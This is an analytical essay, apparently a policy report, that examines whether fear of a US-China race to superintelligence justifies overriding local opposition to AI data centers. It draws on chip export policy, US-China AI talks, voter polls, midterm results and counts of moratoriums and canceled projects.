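A joint pause would be easier to reach if China were not trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and largely agree. They see no sign in China's public statements or behavior that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls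 of the nuclear arms race.

The explicit proposals for a race came from Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. But public statements are limited evidence of whether a government is racing, because one racing in secret would say much the same as one that was not.

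Some Chinese companies also say openly that they are pursuing AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had made AGI the company's primary objective, and they list Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence. Companies lead American development too, so it would be inconsistent to count OpenAI's ambitions as American racing and ignore Alibaba's. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is strongest if it refers to the Chinese state and its plans for lasting dominance.

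Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, more usefully describes China as running several races at once. One is for influence through open models, which other countries can download and adapt. In July 2026 China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization for this purpose. It began with 29 countries, none of them a large Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The organization promises to share AI with developing countries instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

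Open models also appeal to users in richer countries. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff when they tried to defend themselves against OpenAI's agents. They used an open model from China instead. The United States could therefore reach superintelligence first and still lose customers and influence to China, and a pause in frontier AI development would not end that competition.

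The best open models are Chinese and trail the strongest American models by some months, but the gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, was expected to supply only 4% as much total computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis cited by Anthropic and reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories keep up partly by using smuggled chips and renting American computing power in foreign data centers.

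These figures support the premise that China is close enough to benefit from an American pause. They do not show that China would win a race for superintelligence, especially if computing power matters more as AI takes over research. They also suggest that the size of the American lead depends heavily on whom Washington allows to buy American chips.

### Selling chips to the rival

If American officials believed that AI would decide which country dominates the world, they would have good reason not to sell China the hardware for it. Yet the Trump administration has repeatedly loosened its export controls and agreed to let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

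Anthropic has pressed the objection hardest. Chhabra told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In a paper on the rivalry in 2028, Anthropic warned that an authoritarian victory might come "on the back of American compute". Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and does not sell chips, so export controls suit it commercially. But the argument follows from premises the administration says it accepts.

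Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the administration's reply on CNBC in July 2025, when it was letting Nvidia resume sales of the weaker H20 chip to China. He said the United States would keep its best chips from China but wanted to sell enough to make Chinese developers depend on American technology. The reply makes sense if the race is for market share over many years, but is less convincing if the first country to reach superintelligence wins permanently. A Chinese laboratory could use the chips to train a model long before its dependence on Nvidia gave Washington real influence.

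The sales may not have helped China much so far. The chips that Washington had licensed were still not shipping in September 2026, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In November the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips again.

The licensed sales of advanced chips to China show that the administration will risk part of the American lead for something else it wants, such as trade. This does not refute the race argument, because inconsistent officials can still be right about China. But the sales make it harder to tell a town worried about its wells, or a legislature that wants safety tests, that no risk to the lead is acceptable. They also add directly to China's computing power, whereas a town that refuses a rezoning only moves one building elsewhere.

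### The Accord and the talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. The subject came up again in several places within a week in late September, including the UN Security Council, where Amodei and Altman spoke on September 23. Amodei suggested starting with limits that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify compliance. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg observes that this undercut the industry's usual claim to be trapped in a race.

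The Trump administration began negotiating with China over AI safety while it was still rejecting international control of AI in public. Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 24 he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The two governments agreed on an AI safety channel by the end of the visit, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

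Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence." The companies promised internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight, but these promises are not legally binding, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give them legal force.

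The Accord addresses part of the safety objection without slowing anyone down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the same occasion, Trump also backed the rapid expansion of data centers despite local concerns, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). But he had accepted that companies could submit to audits without losing to China. Two years earlier, opponents of California's SB 1047, which would have required audits by law, had told Governor Newsom that the bill would help China take the lead.

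Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026), which also reported the new chip limits. Trump said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US government said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

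Nothing announced so far limits how powerful a model either country may build. A channel for reporting incidents could still help, because governments that share information about accidents may come to agree on how dangerous AI is. In the game, that could move both of them toward the columns where a pause can hold. The talks could fail over chips, since Xi's main requests included looser export controls and Amodei's plan depends on keeping the controls in place.

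Trump still relies on the race argument, which he gave as his first reason for refusing to slow down. The companies that used to rely on it now use it differently. In 2023 Amodei cited America's adversaries as a reason not to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he now wants an American law with "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and he does not make that law conditional on China acting first.

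In December, Anthropic's CEO said he would support a full pause if China joined and both sides could verify it, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). Fear of China can therefore be used to argue for a treaty as well as against stopping. The condition could also become a permanent excuse, since a company can safely endorse a pause it never expects to happen. A company would show its intent better by funding and staffing verification, or by accepting the American speed limits before China agrees to anything, than by making another statement of support.

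## What polls, elections and project counts show

In polls about the AI buildout near their homes, American voters respond fairly well to the race argument when they hear it by itself, but they usually put water, electricity bills or jobs first when they have to choose.

### Testing the argument as a message

The Rainey Center, a think tank that favors building data centers, tested the argument twice in 2026. In its May poll, 1,010 registered voters heard eight messages in favor of data centers and said whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. One message warned that without investment in data centers, "China will beat America in the AI arms race." Its net score, the percentage of voters it made more likely to support construction minus the percentage it made less likely, was +30. The highest-scoring message got +37.

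In July the Rainey Center asked another 1,017 voters to choose between pairs of arguments. *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) reports that the argument about the AI arms race won 40% of its matchups, while the one about blue-collar jobs won 65%. The table compares results for similar messages in the two polls.

| Message | Net score in May | Matchups won in July |
|---|---|---|
| New data centers bring their own power and recycle water | +37 | 57% |
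| They create blue-collar jobs | +35 | 65% |
| AI keeps prices low | +33 | 57% |
| AI keeps the economy growing | +31 | 60% |
| Without data centers, China wins the AI arms race | +30 | 40% |
| Data centers support everyday uses, such as streaming | +26 | 34% |
| Without data centers here, Americans' data ends up in China | +24 | 39% |

The two results are compatible because a voter who liked both the China and jobs messages could say so in May but had to pick one in July. The race argument attracts more people than it puts off, but most voters find other reasons for building data centers more convincing.

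Neither poll measured how many voters would change their position because of the argument. Voters rated their own reactions, and someone who already supports data centers can call a message persuasive without changing position. Even the claim that the Chinese government would be able to access family photos and passwords scored +24, so some people were probably agreeing with whatever they heard. To measure an effect, pollsters would have to give the message to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves' support for data centers, but the Rainey Center had no such control group.

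Many developers could not honestly use the top message in May, which was that new data centers bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid. Nearly every large data center needs a grid connection.

### Choosing between China and local concerns

Another question in the May poll was closer to the choice a town council faces. The center told voters that if the United States did not build enough data centers, companies might build them in other countries, including China. It then asked whether the country should make building easier or put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centers went overseas. Voters chose local concerns by 48% to 28%. The gap had doubled since February, to 20 points.

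The question's wording was fairly mild on both sides. It listed higher local electricity demand, rather than higher bills, as the drawback of building at home, and more data centers overseas, rather than losing the lead in AI, as the drawback of putting local concerns first. Republicans split evenly, 39% to 39%, while Democrats and independents strongly preferred local concerns. Only voters who called themselves very conservative preferred building at home.

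The center also asked voters to rank seven priorities for data centers, and beating China in AI came last, with 10% putting it first and 36% putting it last. But 21% put protecting Americans' personal data from foreign access first, almost as many as chose land, water and natural resources. Many voters therefore worry about foreign threats, but more about their data than about which country leads in AI. Yet the argument about data stored in China did badly in July, perhaps because people did not believe that refusing a data center would send their photos there.

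The Center Square, a news service, got a similar result in June from 2,585 registered voters, according to Beecher Local's *Poll*. In that survey, 54% said more data centers were not worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% said they were important for national security and competing with China. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, 44% to 41%, but Kamala Harris voters said the data centers were not worth the strain by 63% to 19%.

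Someone could agree with both of those answers, so the poll shows which concern people put first, not how many reject the race argument. Mike Noble, whose firm conducted the poll, thought data center supporters' messaging had been poor. That may be part of the reason, but the Rainey Center wrote its China message to persuade people, and that message still lost most of its matchups.

Opposition to local data centers grew during 2026 even as politicians talked more about China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of adults in a nationally representative survey of 1,320 in June and July opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Majorities of both parties were opposed, including 54% of Republicans. Heavy and light AI users were about equally likely to object.

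The Annenberg researchers also asked what effect AI would have on American competition with China. Negative answers exceeded positive ones by 38 points. This fits poorly with the race argument, which presents AI as the way to win that competition. However, some respondents may have meant that AI would make the rivalry more dangerous, not that it would put the United States behind.

On safety, 68% of respondents to an Annenberg poll said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little. But the question did not ask people to choose between regulation and staying ahead of China, so it is unclear how many would give the same answer after hearing the race argument.

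*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, uses a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans to examine support for a nearby data center. The expected effect on the community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, including electricity prices. This is a correlation, and people who dislike a project for some other reason may also say it would make life worse. The survey didn't ask about national security. Still, it suggests that Christine Ellis's question about what Chandler would gain from the project was typical.

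### The November 2026 midterms

Voters punished officials over data centers and power bills before 2026. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports that voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed the entire town council in 2024 after it approved an Amazon project. In 2025, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission by more than 25 points after campaigning largely on utility costs. Two months after the Republican primary defeats in Utah, top Republicans were saying that data centers alone could make them lose control of the US Senate, according to *The data center era that's reshaping America* (VandeHei, 2026).

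Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November. But AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The size of the Democratic victory also makes it unlikely that any one issue explains it. The result therefore does not show that voters rejected the race argument, but it also gives no sign that the argument helped the party that used it most.

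Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favoring safety rules did well. One industry group, Leading the Future, had reportedly raised $125 million by April. Tran observed that groups on both sides mostly talked about innovation, regulation and geopolitical competition, while people near data centers worried about costs. The industry's poor results fit what the polls found about its message, but candidates can lose for many reasons unrelated to the groups supporting them.

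The positions candidates took are better evidence of what politicians thought voters wanted. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 20 nominees in states that expect much of the country's new data center capacity (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, 2026). Nine wanted to pause construction and the other 11 wanted to impose conditions on it, with little difference between the parties. If the race argument won many votes, a few of them would probably have used it to campaign for building without new conditions.

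### What counts as a blocked project

Public opposition can be strong without reducing how much the country builds. Its most common sign is the local moratorium. Local governments passed very few before 2026. They passed 173 in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). By the end of October, they had passed more than 300.

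Most moratoriums last 6 to 12 months, so the total is larger than the number in force at any one time. Davis and Olson used data collected by Michael Bommarito, who had earlier counted 222 moratoriums in 30 states by April, including some on solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage (Bommarito 2026, *Moratorium Nation*). Only 148 of the 222 were in force, according to Bommarito's website, also called *Moratorium Nation*. Another 24 were pending or proposed, and the other 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded by local officials.

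The count also misses some opposition, because Pennsylvania and Virginia do not allow local moratoriums. Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, concluded that they could not stop accepting applications, so they ended the automatic right to build data centers there. Each new one needs special approval.

Two organizations count the projects, and they define a blocked project differently. Data Center Watch, part of the research firm 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed, usually in one combined figure. It found at least 48 such projects in 2025, worth $156 billion. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 in the first three months of 2026, worth about $130 billion. The number fell to 45 in the second quarter, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

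Totals that combine blocked and delayed projects are hard to interpret, because a project that loses a few months can count as much as one that its developer abandons. Data Center Watch separated the two in its first summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which counted $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed projects that might still go ahead.

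Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts only projects that developers canceled after local opposition. This definition is narrower than the one behind the figure of 48 for 2025, so both counts can be right. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro found 2 cancellations in 2023, 6 in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, and that the 2025 projects would have needed at least 4.7 GW. Fortune (2026) reported that developers canceled more than 20 others in the first quarter of 2026.

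Heatmap's definition is more useful for judging the race argument, because a canceled project is a more definite loss than a delayed one. But a company that cancels at one site may build the same capacity at another, and neither tracker subtracts those replacements. A local refusal is also not always final. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after a local vote against it.

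The latest figures are higher again. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, November 2026) estimates that $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter.

Local opposition is also only one cause of delay. In February 2026, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reported an estimate that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. Some news outlets soon claimed that half of American capacity for 2026 would be late or canceled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes the claim and traces it to a Bloomberg article about the buildout's dependence on electrical parts from China. Overruling town councils would not fix any delays caused by that dependence.

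### Capacity under construction

SemiAnalysis checked which individual projects the moratoriums would affect. In October it found about 21 GW of planned capacity in areas with moratoriums but expected only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, to be late as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The 2.3 GW equals about 6% of the 38 GW the firm expected to open in 2027. In a similar estimate a month earlier, most of the projects not expected to be late either had legal protection from the moratorium or would not need the affected approval until after it expired.

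SemiAnalysis sells data on the industry and is openly enthusiastic about the buildout. Its method is still better than adding up moratoriums, many of which cover places where nobody plans to build. But the October estimate left out Texas, where the state's environmental regulator had stopped issuing permits to data centers in September.

Most of the data center capacity due to open in 2027 is already far along. Barkin and colleagues calculated that builders had started work on roughly three quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 leading states. Davis and Olson mapped 181 sites under construction and 539 more in planning. They also wrote that the American industry might add more than 50 GW in 2027, but that forecast is for the whole world. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) explains the basis for the forecast, including more than 24 GW in advanced construction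 at just 40 campuses.

The opposition could have a much larger effect in 2028. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 GW that year, and developers have not started building most of it. Nearly 30% would be in Texas, so a long permit freeze there alone could reduce the national total. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that the states where a candidate favored a pause had about 30 GW of capacity planned for 2028. If the less restrictive candidate won in each state, the capacity at risk would fall to 5.7 GW.

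### One site's share of the total

According to the race argument, a council should consider the national effect of its decision, and that effect can be estimated. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that American data centers will use 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. A 100 MW site would be about 0.15% of the 2027 total, and a 1.5 GW site would be about 2.3%.

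Those percentages are slightly too high. The bank expects the country to have about 95 GW of data center capacity by the end of 2027 and assumes that data centers will use 70% of it, which gives 66 GW. Developers describe a site by its full capacity, so 95 GW is the better figure for comparison.

| | Share of 66 GW in use | Share of 95 GW of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A 100 MW site | 0.15% | 0.11% |
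| The site Chandler refused (150 MW) | 0.23% | 0.16% |
| A 1.5 GW site, the limit for Stratos's first phase | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 300 sites of 100 MW each | 45% | 32% |

Each site's share also depends on which estimate of total data center power use is chosen. S&P Global (2026) estimated that data centers drew about 64 GW in 2025, roughly twice Goldman's figure for that year, partly because S&P's estimate includes sites that mine cryptocurrency. Each site's share of S&P's total would be even smaller.

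The last row of the table shows the most capacity the country could lose from 300 refusals of that size, because it assumes that no developer builds elsewhere. The actual loss is the number of refusals multiplied by the average size of a site and by the fraction of projects that developers don't replace. With 300 refusals, the country would lose 3 GW, or about 3% of national capacity, if developers replaced nine out of ten projects, and 15 GW, or about 16%, if they replaced half.

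Nobody has a good estimate of how many projects developers replace, but there is reason to think the share is large. Goldman's analysts note that developers often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only at the best site, so a council may turn down an application the developer would have dropped anyway. Replacing a project gets harder as more places refuse, especially since a site also needs power.

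The race argument is weak at a single hearing, even if all its claims about China are true. A council that refuses a 100 MW site reduces national capacity by at most about 0.1%, and probably by less, so a member who worries about China could still reasonably vote no.

There is some evidence that refusals encourage other refusals, as a defender of the argument could reply. Data Center Watch says that communities have learned an "opposition playbook", and Fortune reported that the number of active opposition groups it tracks rose from 396 to 833 in one quarter. But even if one refusal led to ten more of the same size, and no developer built elsewhere, the country would lose only a little over 1% of its capacity.

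The argument is stronger when the decision covers many sites at once. In October 2026 Amazon's cloud division warned about the combined effect of 100 proposed bans, according to TechRadar's *AWS says 100 proposed AI data center bans will cause damage*. A president, Congress or the governor of a state as large as Texas can affect several percent of national capacity with one decision. These officials have good reason to ask how much capacity the United States would lose or get late. They can't work that out from the number of bans, as SemiAnalysis's figures of 21 GW and 2.3 GW show.

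Even if the national loss turned out to be large, overriding towns to prevent it would be unpopular. In the Rainey Center's May poll, 48% of voters said a community should have the main say over a data center through a public vote, and only 9% said the federal government should. Two thirds wanted developers to sign agreements on local hiring, infrastructure and payments to the community before building.
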